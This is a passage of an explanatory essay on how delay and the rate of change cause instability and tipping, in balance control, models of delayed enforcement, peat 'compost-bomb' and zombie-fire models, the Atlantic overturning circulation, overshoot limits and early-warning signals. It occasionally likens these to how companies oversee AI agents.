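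Forecasting doesn't remove the harm caused by delay. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, study a person balancing a stick on one hand, with a typical delay τ of 0.3 seconds between seeing and moving. They prove that the worst-case amplification of measurement errors is at least e^(pτ), where p is the rate at which a small tilt grows if nobody corrects it. The bound holds however the brain processes the information, including by forecasting. It is about 2.6 for a light stick with an effective length of one metre and about 6.5 for one a quarter as long, so short sticks are harder to balance.

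For a growing harm, the corresponding factor is how many times larger the harm gets during the delay. If the number of accounts doubles every hour, a three-hour delay multiplies any counting error by eight. A security team that counts 11 accounts when there are 10 prepares for 88 instead of 80. With a ten-hour delay, the same mistake would make its estimate off by 1,024 accounts.

A forecast also fails if nobody knows how long the response will take. Control theorists therefore study the longest delay one controller can tolerate while also working at every shorter delay, which *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) defines as the maximum delay margin. For an unstable system, this margin can be finite even with the best linear controller with fixed rules. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) reports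 that the general problem of finding the margin remained unsolved. An office that responds in two hours on a weekday but two days over a holiday is closer to this case than to the one where forecasting works at any delay.

### When the response causes the swings

A late correction can destabilise a system that has no tendency to grow. Let x be the deviation from a target, such as the share of agents' actions that a company holds for review, and suppose the company corrects it using figures that are τ old:

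dx/dt = −b x(t − τ)

If the company did nothing, the deviation would stay as it was. Correcting it without a delay would remove it smoothly, but with a delay the company keeps correcting after the deviation has gone and causes a new one in the opposite direction.

To find the limit, look for a swing that neither grows nor shrinks, x = sin(ωt). Its rate of change is ω cos(ωt), and the correction is −b sin(ωt − ωτ). The two are equal if ω = b and ωτ = π/2, which means that the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The swings die away if bτ is below π/2, or about 1.57, and grow if it is above. With a correction rate of 0.2 a day, the longest tolerable delay is 7.85 days. (To avoid any overshoot at all, bτ must be no more than about 0.37, which allows only 1.8 days.)

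Suppose the figures are five days old. At a correction rate of 0.2 a day, bτ is 1, so the deviation swings back and forth a little and then disappears. If impatient managers double the rate to 0.4, bτ becomes 2 and each swing is larger than the last. Correcting more gently, or even leaving the deviation alone, would have worked better. This failure has no critical rate, because no outside driver is changing. It depends on the strength of the response multiplied by its delay.

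Delay is rarely the only cause of an accident. Sriwijaya Air flight 182 crashed shortly after take-off in January 2021. The official report, cited by van Beers and colleagues, attributed the loss of control to a build-up of faults in the aircraft, together with overcompensation and delayed reaction by the control systems.

### Itkin's model of a delayed institution

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, applies the second limit to an institution that punishes bad behaviour. Members of a population either conform or behave "radically", which pays better but risks punishment. If x is now the radical share of the population, it changes according to

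dx/dt = x(1 − x)[B − C p(x(t − τ))]

where B is the extra benefit of radical behaviour, C is the cost of being punished and p is the probability of punishment. The institution raises p along an S-shaped curve as the radical share increases, but it works from the share τ earlier. At equilibrium, the expected punishment exactly cancels the benefit. Small deviations from that equilibrium obey the equation of the previous example, so it is stable only if bτ is below π/2.

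The value of b depends partly on how steeply punishment rises. For one set of parameters with a steepness of 10, the critical delay is about 0.47 units of time. If only the steepness changes, doubling to 20, Itkin's formula gives about 0.25. An institution that switches suddenly from tolerance to punishment therefore has to act faster than one that responds gradually. Itkin also proves that the radical share swings only slightly when the delay is just past the critical value. Longer delays produce larger but still bounded swings.

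Itkin then uses a simulation to test whether the mechanism still works in a more complicated population. It has 240 agents in a network of six communities, and at each of 500 steps every agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. The institution averages their activity into an alarm signal and punishes agents with a probability based on the alarm several steps earlier. Itkin compares three types of agent. Fixed agents choose at random with constant probabilities and ignore the alarm. Reactive agents apply a threshold rule to the current signals and have no memory. Learning agents keep a running table of how well each action has been rewarded in each situation. The percentages are the share of 50 runs that ended in "runaway".

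| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Reactive agents turn radical as soon as the alarm falls, and many do so before the delayed punishment arrives. The alarm then rises, and they retreat until it falls again. A small increase in delay changes the outcome sharply, with 90% of runs stable at a delay of two steps but 62% runaway at three. Learning agents remember earlier punishments, so they are slower to exploit a quiet period. The fixed agents' perfect record is guaranteed by design, because agents that ignore the alarm cannot form a feedback loop with it, so it is little evidence of resilience.

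Itkin calls a run "runaway" if the radical share exceeds 40% at any point in the second half. In those runs, the average share over the same period never exceeds 30%, so the population swings widely without radical behaviour taking over. The percentage of runs classed as runaway also depends on the cut-off. At a delay of 20 steps, raising the cut-off from 30% to 50% lowers the rate for reactive agents from 100% to 64%, although the order of the three types stays the same.

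Itkin tried two remedies with learning agents. At a delay of 15 steps, reducing the steepness of the response from 40 to 3 cut runaway from 64% to 16% of runs. In a separate experiment with a delay of six steps, adding a regulator that learned how hard to punish cut runaway from 32% to 20%, while milder oscillation rose from 32% to 40%. With only 50 runs in each group, this smaller drop in runaway could be chance. The regulator received the same delayed information as the institution, which may explain why it did not restore stability.

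None of these figures comes from a real institution. Itkin calls the simplified equation "a caricature, not a forecast", and the simulation isn't based on observed data either. Its steps do not correspond to days or hours. Itkin deliberately chose steep responses for which the theory predicts instability, so the high runaway rates do not show how common the problem is. The agents distinguish only 36 situations and cannot communicate or plan together, unlike many AI agents. In a denser network, 27% of runs with reactive agents ran away even without a delay.

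Delay does not destabilise every such model. Itkin cites work by Iijima (2012) on a class of step-by-step models in which the mixed equilibrium stays stable however long the delay. The simulation supports the narrower claim that if agents respond quickly to signs of enforcement, and enforcement responds late to the agents, their interaction can produce swings that neither would produce alone. The operators of a group of AI agents would have to check its records to find out whether it behaves this way.

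### Delay and mistakes together

Real overseers are often wrong as well as late. A companion paper, *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026), keeps the network of 240 learning agents but adds a classifier that labels their content as harmless, productive or dangerous and is sometimes wrong. It focuses on "bridges", the 12% of agents that do most to connect separate communities. Itkin scores the regulator by a "governance loss", which adds up dangerous activity missed at bridges, wrongful suppression there and the cost of control.

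The loss is 0.039 with a perfect classifier and 0.088 with one that often mistakes innocent content for dangerous content. The population's average payoff, which Itkin calls usefulness, stays between 2.211 and 2.216 throughout, so anyone who watched only that figure would miss the change, though ordinary error rates for the whole population reveal it. The special weight on bridges is also partly an assumption. In the basic model, dangerous content placed at bridges spreads no further than dangerous content placed elsewhere. Position matters only after Itkin adds a process by which content spreads from agent to agent, and then the number of an agent's connections explains the effect.

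Delay and classification errors did not make each other worse in Itkin's 1,400 runs, which combined seven delays with four levels and kinds of error. Runaway occurred in about 6% of runs at delays of up to four steps, 16% at six and 30% at eight, regardless of the errors. Frequent false alarms added about 0.05 to the governance loss at every delay. In this model, making an institution faster reduces only its swings, and making it more accurate reduces only its mistakes.

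The simulation can vary delay and accuracy separately, but an institution may be unable to improve one without worsening the other. Van Beers and colleagues describe this trade-off in drones. Filters remove sensor noise that would otherwise destabilise the controller, but they add a delay that can also destabilise it. Similarly, a company that adds a second reviewer to catch more mistakes may delay every correction.

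## Peat soils in a warming climate

Peat is soil made mostly of partly decayed plants. Estimates of the carbon in northern and Arctic permafrost peat range from about 500 to 1,700 billion tonnes, while the atmosphere holds about 850 billion. A simple model of peat in a warming climate is one of the best-known physical examples of rate-induced tipping. Unlike the prototype, the modelled peat system can do great damage and then return to its equilibrium.

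Microbes in peat feed on dead plants and give off carbon dioxide and heat, which is why a compost heap is warmer than the air around it. When the air warms, the soil warms too, and the microbes work faster and give off more heat. Normally this heat escapes and the soil settles a few degrees above the air. But heat production rises ever more steeply with temperature, while heat loss grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between soil and air. If heat production gets far enough ahead of heat loss, the soil keeps heating itself until its carbon runs out. Luke and Cox (2010), in *Soil carbon and climate change*, named this the "compost-bomb instability".

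### Carbon and temperature

Their model has two variables for each square metre of ground: the carbon in the soil, C, in kilograms, and the soil temperature, T, in degrees Celsius. Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues (2010), in *Excitability in ramped systems*, analyse it in this form, with some symbols changed here:

dC/dt = P − C q(T)

m dT/dt = A C q(T) − h(T − T_air)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
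|---|---|---|
| P | Carbon that plants add | 1.055 kg per m² a year |
| q(T) | Rate at which microbes break down the carbon | 1% a year at 0 °C, and 2.5 times faster for every 10 °C of warming |
| A | Heat from the breakdown of carbon | 39 million joules per kg |
| h | Heat loss to the air | 5.05 million joules per m² a year for each degree of difference |
| m | Heat that warms the soil by one degree | 2.5 million joules per m² |

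The air temperature, T_air, drives the system. If it stays constant, the soil reaches an equilibrium where microbes break down carbon as fast as plants add it. At equilibrium, the microbes produce the same amount of heat in any climate, so the soil is always AP/h, or 8.15 °C, warmer than the air. The equilibrium stock is 50 kg of carbon with the air at 0 °C, but 20 kg at 10 °C, because the microbes break down each kilogram 2.5 times as fast. The equilibrium is stable at every air temperature, so no level of warming can cause a runaway by itself.

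In slow-fast theory, the soil's temperature is the fast variable and its carbon is the slow one. Without the microbes' heat, the temperature would have a response time of m/h, or about six months. Carbon has a response time of about 47 years when the air is at 0 °C. If the air warms by 10 °C, the soil has to lose 30 kg of carbon to reach its new equilibrium, and the decay that removes the carbon also produces heat.

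### The critical rate of warming

With the amount of carbon held fixed, heat loss plotted against soil temperature is a straight line, and heat production is a curve that bends upwards. If there is little carbon, they cross twice. The lower crossing is a stable temperature, and the upper one is a threshold beyond which the soil heats itself. More carbon or warmer air brings the crossings together, until they merge at a fold where the soil is 10.9 °C warmer than the air. Past the fold, heat production exceeds heat loss at every soil temperature.

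Each air temperature therefore has a ceiling on the carbon that the soil can hold without a runaway. At 0 °C the ceiling is 52 kg, just 2 kg above the equilibrium stock, and it falls at a rate of 9.2% per degree of warming. A sudden, lasting warming of 0.42 °C would lower it to 50 kg, and a larger one would start a runaway. A slow warming of many degrees does not start one, because the carbon decays fast enough to stay below the falling ceiling.

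The critical rate of warming is roughly the rate at which the ceiling falls as fast as the soil's carbon stock shrinks. At the ceiling, the soil loses 1.41 kg of carbon a year to microbes and gains 1.055 kg from plants, so its stock shrinks by about 0.69% a year. The ceiling falls equally fast if the air warms by 0.69/9.2, or 0.075 °C a year. For soil that starts at its equilibrium with the air at 0 °C, Wieczorek and colleagues derive a slightly higher rate, about 0.08 °C a year, assuming that temperature adjusts much faster than carbon. In their simulations, the soil followed its equilibrium when the air warmed by 0.075 °C a year but underwent runaway heating at 0.09 °C a year. They estimate that about 20 years of warming at roughly that rate could bring the soil to 100 °C, although the air would have warmed by less than 2 °C.

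The figure of 0.08 °C a year is not a safety limit for all peat, because the critical rate depends on the soil's starting temperature and insulation. The same formula gives a critical rate of 0.2 °C a year for soil that starts with the air at 10 °C, but only 0.03 °C a year at −10 °C. Cold soil is more vulnerable because its carbon decays too slowly to run down as the air warms. If heat escaped twice as easily, the critical rate would be about 0.25 °C a year. If it escaped a little over a quarter less easily, the equilibrium itself could become unstable, and runaway heating could begin even in a constant climate. In *The Effects of Biochemical Energy Release on Soil*, Luke concludes that the soils most at risk combine poor heat transfer with vigorous plant growth and microbes that respond strongly to warmth. Luke also told the University of Exeter's press office that the instability is most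 likely in drying soils under a layer of moss or lichen (*The 'compost bomb' could be linked to peatland forest fires*, 2010).

### Damage followed by recovery

In the simulation at 0.09 °C a year, the runaway ended because the soil had used up the carbon that fuelled it. The soil cooled, plants began to rebuild the carbon, and the soil then followed its equilibrium even though the air kept warming at the same rate. At 0.3 °C a year, the soil went through two runaways before settling down. The critical rate increases as the air gets warmer, which helps explain why a steady rate of warming that is too fast at first can later be slow enough for the soil to follow its equilibrium.

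The soil's tipping is therefore reversible, unlike the extinction of the prey in the predator model. But plants that add 1.055 kg of carbon a year need at least 47 years to replace 50 kg, and in the meantime the lost carbon is in the atmosphere. Comparing only the soil's final state with its equilibrium would miss this temporary loss. The carbon would also warm the air further, which the model leaves out because its air temperature follows a preset path.

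A return to normal is therefore poor evidence that a system stayed within its margin. The same can be true of a computer network. A data theft may stop because the thieves have copied everything they wanted, and the network then works as before even though the secrets are still exposed.

### Zombie fires

The original model leaves out the fact that heat kills microbes. If they broke down all 50 kg of carbon before any heat escaped, the soil would warm by 780 °C, and they would have died long before that. O'Sullivan, Mulchrone and Wieczorek (2022), in *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires*, changed the model so that decay slows sharply above a die-off temperature, which they set at 70 °C in their main simulations. In the revised model, runaway heating stops near 70 °C. The soil stays near that temperature because further warming kills more microbes and reduces heat production, while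 slight cooling lets production rise again. This hot state is "metastable", meaning it lasts a long time but ends when the carbon runs low.

Based on the model, O'Sullivan and colleagues propose that a jump to the hot state is a main cause of "zombie fires", which disappear from the surface of northern peatlands, smoulder underground through the winter and reappear in spring. They tested the idea with weather data from Cherskii, in northern Siberia.

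In one simulation, the average air temperature rose by 4 °C over 200 years, roughly what the Arctic would experience if the world as a whole warmed by 2 °C. The soil jumped to the hot state after only 1.1 °C of warming. It stayed hot for more than a decade, then took over a century to recover. The air in this scenario never warms faster than about 0.05 °C a year. That is below a critical rate of 0.08 °C, but at Cherskii's average temperature of about −10 °C, the critical rate is closer to 0.03 °C.

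In another simulation, a single hot summer had much the same effect, and the soil lost most of its carbon. The simulated heatwave was extreme, peaking at 20 °C above the normal July average and staying at least 10 °C above normal for about three months. The Arctic's record high of 38 °C, set in 2020, shows that such heat can occur briefly, but it isn't evidence that the heat can last a season.

Whether a heatwave tips the soil depends on how long it lasts. In simulations without seasons, O'Sullivan and colleagues applied heatwaves that peaked at 15 °C above normal and measured their duration as the time spent above half the peak. A 96-day heatwave tipped the soil and a 48-day one did not, with the threshold at about 74 days. The shorter heatwave is an overshoot: the air gets far hotter than the soil's carbon stock could withstand for long, but it cools before the soil has warmed enough for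 runaway warming to begin.

*Zombie fires in the Arctic smoulder underground and refuse to die*, a 2024 article in The Conversation, sums up the team's finding as "it is not the heat, it is the rate". That is a fair description of warming over decades, but it fits heatwaves less well, because a heatwave that rises and falls quickly is safer than a slower one with the same peak.

Neither version of the model has a strict threshold, because the soil returns to its equilibrium from any starting point. A range of warming rates, instead of a single critical rate, separates soil that follows its equilibrium from soil that tips, but the range can be so narrow that it is effectively a threshold. When O'Sullivan and colleagues held the air at 0 °C and varied the initial carbon, one soil cooled directly, while another whose initial carbon matched the first soil's to 16 decimal places jumped to the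 hot state before cooling.

### Adding depth to the soil

Both versions give the soil a single temperature, but real peat is warmer in some layers than in others. *The compost bomb instability in the continuum limit* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2021) models heat spreading vertically and carbon becoming scarcer with depth. The runaway still occurs in this model, even though heat flows away from the warmest layers. With realistic heat conduction, it takes less warming to trigger than in the one-temperature version, because decay speeds up so steeply with temperature that the extra heat produced in the warm layers exceeds the reduction in the cool ones.

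In Clarke and colleagues' standard case, a rapid and lasting warming of around 10 °C could start a runaway, and so could a yearly cycle that swings about 30 °C either side of the average, as happens in parts of Siberia. A daily cycle would have to swing by an implausible 100 °C, because the soil has no time to respond. Clarke and colleagues kept the amount of carbon fixed, which is reasonable over a few seasons but leaves out the competition between warming and carbon loss. Their results therefore support the fast half of the mechanism but don't give a critical rate for decades of warming.

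O'Sullivan and colleagues also compared their model with a more detailed simulation by Khvorostyanov and colleagues of a soil column 12 metres deep near Cherskii. To make the comparison, they gave their model the column's much lower input of plant carbon, switched off decay in frozen soil and lowered the die-off temperature to 30 °C. In both models, the permafrost thawed, and the soil heated suddenly, stayed hot for about half a century and then cooled abruptly. The match is good evidence that the two-variable model captures what happens in the larger one, but both could still be wrong about real peat.

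### Evidence from fires and laboratories

Zombie fires are well documented. More than 100 were burning in British Columbia at the start of 2024, according to the article in The Conversation. Near Oymyakon, in north-eastern Siberia, such fires have lasted through several winters and account for about 3.5% of the area that burns each year. Most scientists think they are remnants of ordinary surface fires. Spring sightings can't confirm this, because a fire that survived the winter underground looks the same whether a surface fire or microbes started it. A zombie fire in a place where nothing had burned before would be stronger evidence that microbes can start them.

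Compost heaps can catch fire without a spark, and one probably caused a large fire on the edge of London during the 2022 heatwave. Peat can also ignite without a spark, at least when heated in an oven. In *Self-ignition of natural fuels* (2017), Restuccia, Huang and Rein heated cubes of dried peat, some mixed with sand, in 39 experiments. Almost pure peat ignited at about 172 °C in a cube 5 cm wide and at 139 °C in one 15 cm wide. Larger samples ignite at lower temperatures because they have less surface area relative to their volume and so lose heat less easily.

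Restuccia and colleagues extrapolate from oven experiments to open ground and estimate that peat would have to be 8.8 metres thick to ignite in air at 40 °C. They do not expect layers of 1 to 5 metres to ignite at natural temperatures. This counts against spontaneous fires in most northern peat, but it does not directly test the compost bomb. The ovens were too hot for microbes to survive, so the heat came from chemical oxidation. The samples were also dry, and the extrapolation assumes that oxygen reaches the whole layer, which does not happen in waterlogged peat.

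The computer model in *Spontaneous ignition of soils* (Yuan and Restuccia, 2021) includes drying and microbial heat, and it predicted the ignition temperatures in 13 laboratory experiments to within 5 °C. It implies that a layer as shallow as 1.5 metres can ignite, but only where the air averages more than 40 °C, far hotter than any Arctic summer.

The hot state in the zombie-fire model is at 70 to 80 °C, and the model has no ignition process that would turn hot soil into fire. It also leaves out moisture, which strongly affects how fast microbes work. O'Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed the jump to the hot state in the field or produced it in a laboratory. The critical rate is also untested, because the oven experiments looked for a dangerous temperature rather than a dangerous rate of warming. A direct test would warm deep samples of moist, living peat by the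 same amount at different rates and check whether only those warmed quickly jump to the hot state.

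## The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. The flow at 26° N is about 17 sverdrups, or 17 million cubic metres of water a second. The circulation partly sustains itself through the salt-advection feedback, which *Meltwater from West Antarctic ice sheet tipping affects AMOC resilience* explains. If the North Atlantic becomes fresher, less water sinks there, so the circulation weakens and brings less salt north, which freshens the North Atlantic further. Other feedbacks resist the change. According to *Opportunities for Earth Observation to Inform Risk Management for Ocean Tipping Points*, the circulation tips only when the salt feedback outweighs them.

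The evidence for a critical rate of warming comes from models, because researchers can't warm the real ocean at different speeds and compare the results. Some of these models have only a few variables, like the peat models, while others simulate the whole climate.

### Experiments on the speed of change

In 1997, Thomas Stocker and Andreas Schmittner found an early example in a model with three ocean basins, each averaged from east to west. The circulation collapsed when the heating effect of greenhouse gases rose quickly, but not when it rose more slowly, as van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) recount in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*.

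In *Risk of tipping the overturning circulation*, Lohmann and Ditlevsen (2021) increased meltwater from ice in a global ocean model. The circulation collapsed when the meltwater increased quickly, but not when it increased more slowly to the same level, even though the melt never crossed a critical threshold.

However, the model had no well-defined critical rate. The modelled ocean varies chaotically, so its state when the melt speeds up differs from run to run, and that state can decide the outcome. *Phase tipping* (Alkhayuon, Tyson and Wieczorek, 2021) shows a similar effect in a simpler model of predators and prey, whose numbers rise and fall in a regular cycle rather than chaotically. The same sudden drop in the prey's resources causes extinction at some points in the cycle but not at others.

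Ten runs of a NASA climate model under the same mid-range emissions scenario show a similar spread. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* reports that the circulation stayed relatively strong in eight runs and became much weaker in the other two.

A collapse may also happen in stages. *Multistability and Intermediate Tipping of the Atlantic Ocean Circulation* (2023) reports 2.75 million years of simulations in which the circulation had up to nine stable states under the same conditions. As meltwater increased, the circulation jumped between such states well before it collapsed, and its path depended on how fast the meltwater increased. Someone who expected only a strong state and a collapsed one could mistake an early jump for the collapse.

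### The newest climate models

Van Westen and colleagues tested the effect of the rate of change in a full climate model, the Community Earth System Model. They raised carbon dioxide (CO2) from its pre-industrial level of 285 parts per million (ppm) to about four times that, at three different speeds.

| Yearly rise in CO2 | Length of run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm | 1,750 years | Still strong at 5.5 °C of warming |
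| 2.5 ppm | 350 years | Collapse begins at 2.02 °C |
| 5.0 ppm | 175 years | Collapse begins at 1.99 °C |

CO2 in the real atmosphere rose by an average of 2.6 ppm a year between 2015 and 2025. In the slow run, the circulation stayed strong for centuries after the temperature passed 2 °C, although the two faster runs alone would suggest a threshold there.

In the fast runs, surface water in the north became lighter faster than the water below it and stopped sinking. The salt feedback then weakened the circulation further. In the slow run, the deeper water had time to adjust. More evaporation and less melting sea ice also made the Atlantic saltier, which stabilised the circulation. Warming weakens the circulation within years or decades, but the stabilising change takes centuries because the extra salt has to spread through the deep ocean. A similar problem occurs in peat when its temperature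 rises faster than its carbon can decay.

A simpler model with five boxes of water shows how this can produce a critical rate. If the northern air warms by 5 °C, the largest freshwater input the circulation can withstand falls from 0.486 to 0.342 sverdrups. With a constant input of 0.40, the circulation therefore collapses however slowly the air warms, which is bifurcation-induced tipping. Van Westen and colleagues then let the input fall by 0.0325 sverdrups for each degree the northern ocean warms, to imitate the drying in the larger model. When the air warms by 0.01 °C a year, the ocean eventually warms by 3 °C and the input falls to 0.30, which the circulation can withstand. When the air warms by 0.05 °C a year, the limit falls below the input before the ocean has warmed enough to reduce it, and the circulation collapses.

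They call this rate-induced tipping because a strong circulation remains stable if warming is slow. Unlike in the prototype, the state of the system also affects one of its drivers, because the ocean's temperature affects how much fresh water enters it.

The large model showed this behaviour only after van Westen and colleagues added a constant 0.45 sverdrups of fresh water to the North Atlantic. This is close to the 0.5 sverdrups at which the model's circulation collapses without any warming, a threshold about 65 times the rate at which Greenland's ice now melts. They regard the addition as a correction, because climate models tend to make the circulation too stable. In a mid-range emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with 0.45 sverdrups added but recovered with only 0.18. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular critical rate.

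Van Westen and colleagues also estimate a critical warming rate for the real world. An indicator based on other climate models suggests that a collapse could begin around 2060, at 2.5 °C of warming. Getting there from today's 1.5 °C would take about 0.29 °C of warming a decade, which they call the implied critical rate. But this is only the rate needed to go from one temperature to the other by 2060. To show that slower warming would prevent the collapse, researchers would have to run the same models with slower warming.

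Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*. They used EC-Earth3, a model that reproduces the circulation's present strength well, to simulate very high emissions, which warmed the world by 5.5 °C by 2100 and nearly 11 °C by 2300. Half of the runs also included large amounts of meltwater from Greenland, exceeding 0.3 sverdrups by 2300.

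By then, the circulation had weakened from 17 to 7.5 sverdrups without the extra meltwater and to about 3.5 with it, which is close to some definitions of collapse. Even with the meltwater, the decline was not abrupt and stayed proportional to the total CO2 emitted for as long as emissions continued. Mehling and colleagues then started from the conditions of 2250, switched off the extra meltwater and gradually returned CO2 to its 2015 level. Within 50 years of CO2 reaching that level, the circulation had recovered to about 20 sverdrups at 40° N, with or without the earlier meltwater, so in the terms used for oversight it had fallen far behind but had not tipped.

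Climate models consistently project that the circulation will weaken this century, but they differ on whether it will tip. Mehling and colleagues note that the circulation recovered fully in seven of the eight models they examined when CO2 rose to four times its pre-industrial level and then fell back. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, found no abrupt collapse before 2100 in the models it reviewed for its Sixth Assessment Report. But it lowered its confidence in that finding from high to medium, partly because most models leave out Greenland's meltwater.

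Some of the disagreement may come from the conditions tested. Fresh water affects the circulation less in a very warm ocean, so Mehling and colleagues suggest that strong melting with moderate warming could be riskier than their own extreme scenario. Their runs also lasted only a few centuries, which may be too short to reveal a delayed collapse. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) points to rate-induced collapses in both ocean-only and full climate models, but says it is an open question how often they occur in the most advanced models.

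### Safe overshoot

A driver can exceed a bifurcation threshold for a while without causing a collapse, because a system takes time to move away even after its equilibrium has disappeared. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber published an inverse-square law for such overshoots in 2019, and Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin refer to it in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026). Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues examined overshoots of climate thresholds in a 2021 *Nature* paper.

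The law follows from the simplest equation for a system near a fold:

dx/dt = ap + bx²

Here p is how far the driver is above its threshold, x is the state measured from the fold, and a and b are positive constants. When p is negative, x has a stable equilibrium below zero and an unstable one the same distance above zero. The two merge at p = 0, and once p is positive, x rises from any starting value.

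Suppose that the driver crosses its threshold, rises to a peak excess of R and returns along a parabola, spending a total time t above the threshold. If s is the time since the peak, then p = R − 4Rs²/t². On the boundary between recovery and collapse, the state moves in a straight line, x = aRs. Substituting this into the equation shows that such a path exists only if Rt² = 4/(ab). The system recovers if

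Rt² < 4/(ab)

and collapses if Rt² is larger. Doubling the time above the threshold therefore reduces the tolerable excess to a quarter.

It is often easier to measure how quickly a system recovers than to measure a and b. If its response time is T when the driver is a distance D below the threshold, then ab = 1/(4DT²), and the condition becomes

t < 4T√(D/R)

The table compares a slow system, with a response time of 50 years, and a fast one, with a response time of six months.

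| Peak excess, as a share of D | Longest safe overshoot, slow system | Longest safe overshoot, fast system |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 years | 20 years |
| 4% | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 25% | 400 years | 4 years |

If governments take 30 years to bring the driver back below its threshold, they can save the slow system in all three cases but the fast system in none. The formula is accurate only near the threshold, when the driver rises and falls smoothly and there are no large random shocks. Its constant depends on the shape of the peak. The formula also leaves out harm done during the overshoot, which may be unacceptable even if the system recovers.

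A long response time was a disadvantage for the linear follower because it increased the lag, but it helps in an overshoot because the system is slow to collapse. Ritchie and colleagues give an example in which a fast-moving driver is safer than a slow one. In their model, the upper of two stable states disappears over a middle range of the driver and reappears beyond it. The system drops to the lower state if the driver crosses this range slowly, but with a quick crossing the upper state returns before the system has moved far.

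The same arithmetic applies to a temporary burst above a critical rate. In the prototype of rate-induced tipping with μ = 1, the excess speed, r − 1, replaces p, and a and b are both 1. If the speed rises smoothly to a peak of 1.25 and falls again, it can stay above the critical rate of 1 for about four units of time without causing tipping.

Late oversight can therefore still work if the system takes longer to collapse than the overseer takes to reverse the excess. The database that repeated requests could overload might have a response time of one minute. If it behaved like this model, it could survive a 25% excess for only eight minutes. An automatic limit on requests could act within that time.

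### Why the usual warnings fail

The overshoot equation also explains the best-known early-warning signals. Below the threshold, the recovery rate is 2√(abD), so when the driver is four times closer to the threshold, the system takes twice as long to recover from a small disturbance. Scientists call this critical slowing down. Because disturbances last longer, they build up and the system's fluctuations grow. In a simple linear model with constant random noise, halving the recovery rate doubles the variance. Each measurement also becomes more similar to the one before, the signal van Beers and colleagues looked for in damaged drones.

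Several teams have reported such signals in records of the Atlantic circulation. Lohmann cautions that the signals rely on the circulation approaching a fold, and that similar signals can come before harmless changes. If several states could follow, even a real signal does not show which one would. Researchers also cannot check the method against earlier collapses caused by human emissions, because there have been none.

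Rate-induced tipping can happen without the equilibrium becoming less stable, so there may be no slowing down to detect beforehand. Ritchie and Sieber added random noise to the prototype and moved its driver at slightly less than the critical speed, so that only noise could cause tipping. When the driver was moving fastest, the similarity between successive measurements had only just begun to increase, and the variance rose noticeably only after that. Both signals still came before the most likely moment of tipping, which was about three response times after the driver's peak speed.

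That may leave too little time to act, especially because analysts need a stretch of past data to estimate either signal. A long stretch mixes old conditions with new ones, while a short one contains too few fluctuations for a reliable estimate. If the driver changes substantially within a few response times, no length avoids both problems.

### New warning methods

Ritchie and colleagues tested a geometric alternative on a simplified model of the Atlantic with two variables, the saltiness of its northern and tropical waters. They increased the input of fresh water over 100 years, held it at its peak, and then reduced it to zero over 200 years. The peak stayed below the level that would cause a collapse by itself. Without random noise, the circulation recovered if the peak lasted 300 years but collapsed if it lasted 400.

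The method calculates the moving threshold between states that will recover and states that will collapse, given the freshwater input still to come. It starts from the known threshold at the end of the episode and works backwards in time. The warning signal is the system's distance from this threshold, which is positive if the system will recover and negative if it will collapse.

To test the signal, they added noise to the 300-year case and compared 100 runs that collapsed with 100 that recovered. After 100 years, when the input of fresh water had just reached its peak, the signal predicted the outcome no better than chance. By year 300 it did somewhat better, and by year 400, just before the input began to fall, it separated the two groups almost perfectly. A warning at that point would leave time to reduce the input faster. The traditional measure, based on how quickly the system recovers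 from disturbances, predicted the outcome about as well as chance until the input reached zero, and then did even worse.

Measuring the saltiness of the northern water worked almost as well, but only with a cut-off that changed over time and that the researchers chose by looking at which runs had collapsed. The geometric signal performed nearly as well with a fixed cut-off of zero, but it requires an accurate model of the system, its present state and the future path of the driver. For the real Atlantic, that path includes decades of emissions policy that nobody has decided.

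The Koopman method describes the system through a set of simple patterns, each of which changes at its own steady rate. It uses them to predict the next observation from the current state and driver, so it does not need the driver's future path. A rising prediction error is the warning, because it can mean that the system is no longer following its driver. In the simplified Atlantic model, the error rose faster before rate-induced collapses than in runs without a collapse, while some traditional warning signals rose in both.

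*Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* also applies the method to the ten NASA runs, using the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, as the driver. The error rose markedly around the year 2150 in the two runs that ended with a weak circulation and stayed comparatively small in the other eight. Two weakening runs are too few to establish how often the method would miss a collapse or raise a false alarm. The result also depends on the choice of driver, and some of the others tested were much less informative.

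A rising error is hard to interpret without runs in which the system does not tip to compare it with. There is only one Atlantic, so nobody can observe what the error would have been if the circulation had kept up. A company that oversees AI agents may be better placed, because it can repeat the same work in a test environment at several speeds and record the signal when its reviewers keep up and when they do not. It would still have to check that the test resembles real use, including in how the agents respond to a growing backlog.

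## Ecosystems and the people who manage them

The managers of a lake or a fishery can limit catches and restore habitat, whereas nobody can directly adjust the Atlantic circulation. The managers' experience helps show how early a warning has to come for people to use it. That depends partly on how a population collapses, and the simplest way is for it to become too small to recover.

### A population with a minimum size

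Some populations shrink once they fall below a certain size, for example because the survivors struggle to find mates. Ecologists call this the Allee effect. The usual model is

dX/dt = gX(K − X)(X − a)

where X is the population, K is the number the habitat can support, a is the minimum size and g sets the speed of change. Zero and K are both stable, and a is the threshold between them. If living conditions get worse, the threshold can rise.

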